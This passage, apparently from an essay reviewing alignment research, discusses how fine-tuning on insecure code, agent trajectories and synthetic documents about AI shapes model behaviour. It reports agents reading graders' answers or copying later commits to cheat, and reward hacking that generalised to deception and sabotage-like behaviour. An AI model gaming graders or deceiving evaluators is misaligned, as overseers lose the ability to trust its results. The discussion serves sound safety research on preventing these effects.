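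The two preference datasets contained nothing malicious, yet training on them produced slightly higher rates than training on misaligned code. *Position*, which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, concludes that harmless changes in the data can also cause the effect. Nearly a quarter of the first model's answers were too incoherent to count, which suggests that the fine-tuning had also disrupted the model more generally. A rate of 4% or 5% on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned bad intentions from bad code.

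Giordani's explanation, which fits some of these results, is that fine-tuning weakens the effects of the earlier training that made the model behave well, so the base model's tendencies return. Giordani compared the probabilities that three versions of the Qwen coding model assigned to a harmful answer about killing dangerous people. The instruction-tuned version assigned it a low probability, while the base model and the version trained on insecure code assigned it similar, higher probabilities.

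Training on secure code didn't have the same effect, so ordinary forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Giordani also compared the gradients that insecure code produced with and without the educational explanation. The two sets of gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, although the code was identical. Giordani doesn't claim that this is proof.

If the explanation is right, the risk depends partly on when a model learns from code changes. Mid-training usually comes before developers teach the model how to behave as an assistant, so there is less good behavior to weaken. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on agent runs would be riskier.

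### Text about how AI systems behave

Training data can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

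*Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a post by a long-standing advocate of the method, reports that filtering out text about misbehaving AI lowered the score only to 31%, so adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. After post-training, the model with good examples was still about four times better. By then the effect of the bad examples had reversed, and under some conditions knowing more about misalignment helped slightly. Adding the good examples only during mid-training gave about a 2.5-fold improvement with roughly a tenth of the data.

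These documents discuss AI, whereas a commit records a change to a program. Agent runs do some of both, since the instructions often tell the model that it is an AI assistant and the rest of the record shows what the assistant did. A run in which the assistant reads the grader's answers is in effect a document about an AI that cheats. If agent runs affect a model as Tice and colleagues' documents did, training on careful runs could improve the model's conduct even outside programming. This is a guess, because their experiment didn't include agent runs.

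### Whether to train models to act at all

The warning about an "agentic supervision signal" comes from the comments on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, which David Krueger posted in January 2023. Krueger almost certainly wrote it, since the commenter defends the post and explains what it meant. The warning goes further than the case for imitation, because if agents are the danger, training on a record of goal-directed work is risky even without a reward.

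Krueger would prefer AI systems to do simpler things that people can judge without help from other AI systems. Predicting a two-line diff with a clear message fits that preference fairly well, because a programmer can check the result in a minute, but predicting the actions in a 200-step run fits it badly. It is unclear from Krueger's remark whether a single diff counts as an agentic signal, though a full trajectory surely does.

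A critic in the same discussion thinks the danger lies mainly in how capable a model is. If developers kept building larger models and only avoided training them to act, anyone could later fine-tune one into an agent. The critic considers this unstable and would rather limit the models' capability.

Kimi-Dev's results support the critic on how much effort that last step takes. Without the extra training, the base model needed about 50 times as many demonstrations, but a few thousand public trajectories were still enough to make it a competent agent. Krueger concedes that someone else may build the agents, and claims only that a developer who abstains won't have built them.

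### RL after imitation

Developers rarely have to choose between imitation and RL. Kimi-Dev and Meta's Code World Model were both trained on recorded work and then with RL, so the behavior of an agent trained this way depends on how the two stages interact.

Imitation can make reward hacking easier to learn. RL can reinforce a shortcut only if the model tries it, and a model is more likely to try a shortcut it has learned from demonstrations. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a shortcut in each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is 1.6%. If imitation raises the chance per attempt to 2%, the chance over 16 attempts rises to 28%. Demonstrations of honest solutions help RL in the same way.

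Reward hacking can lead to problems beyond bad code. Thaman, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model which learned to hack rewards in coding environments also showed deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations. Certain countermeasures reduced these effects.

Developers can also remove the shortcuts. When Thaman made the benchmark's environments harder to exploit, the rate of cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the agents solved as many tasks as before. In the log task, hiding the grader's folder was enough to make o3 do the work honestly. Similarly, removing later commits from a repository before an agent starts would prevent it from copying the fix, so that shortcut would neither appear in demonstrations nor earn rewards.
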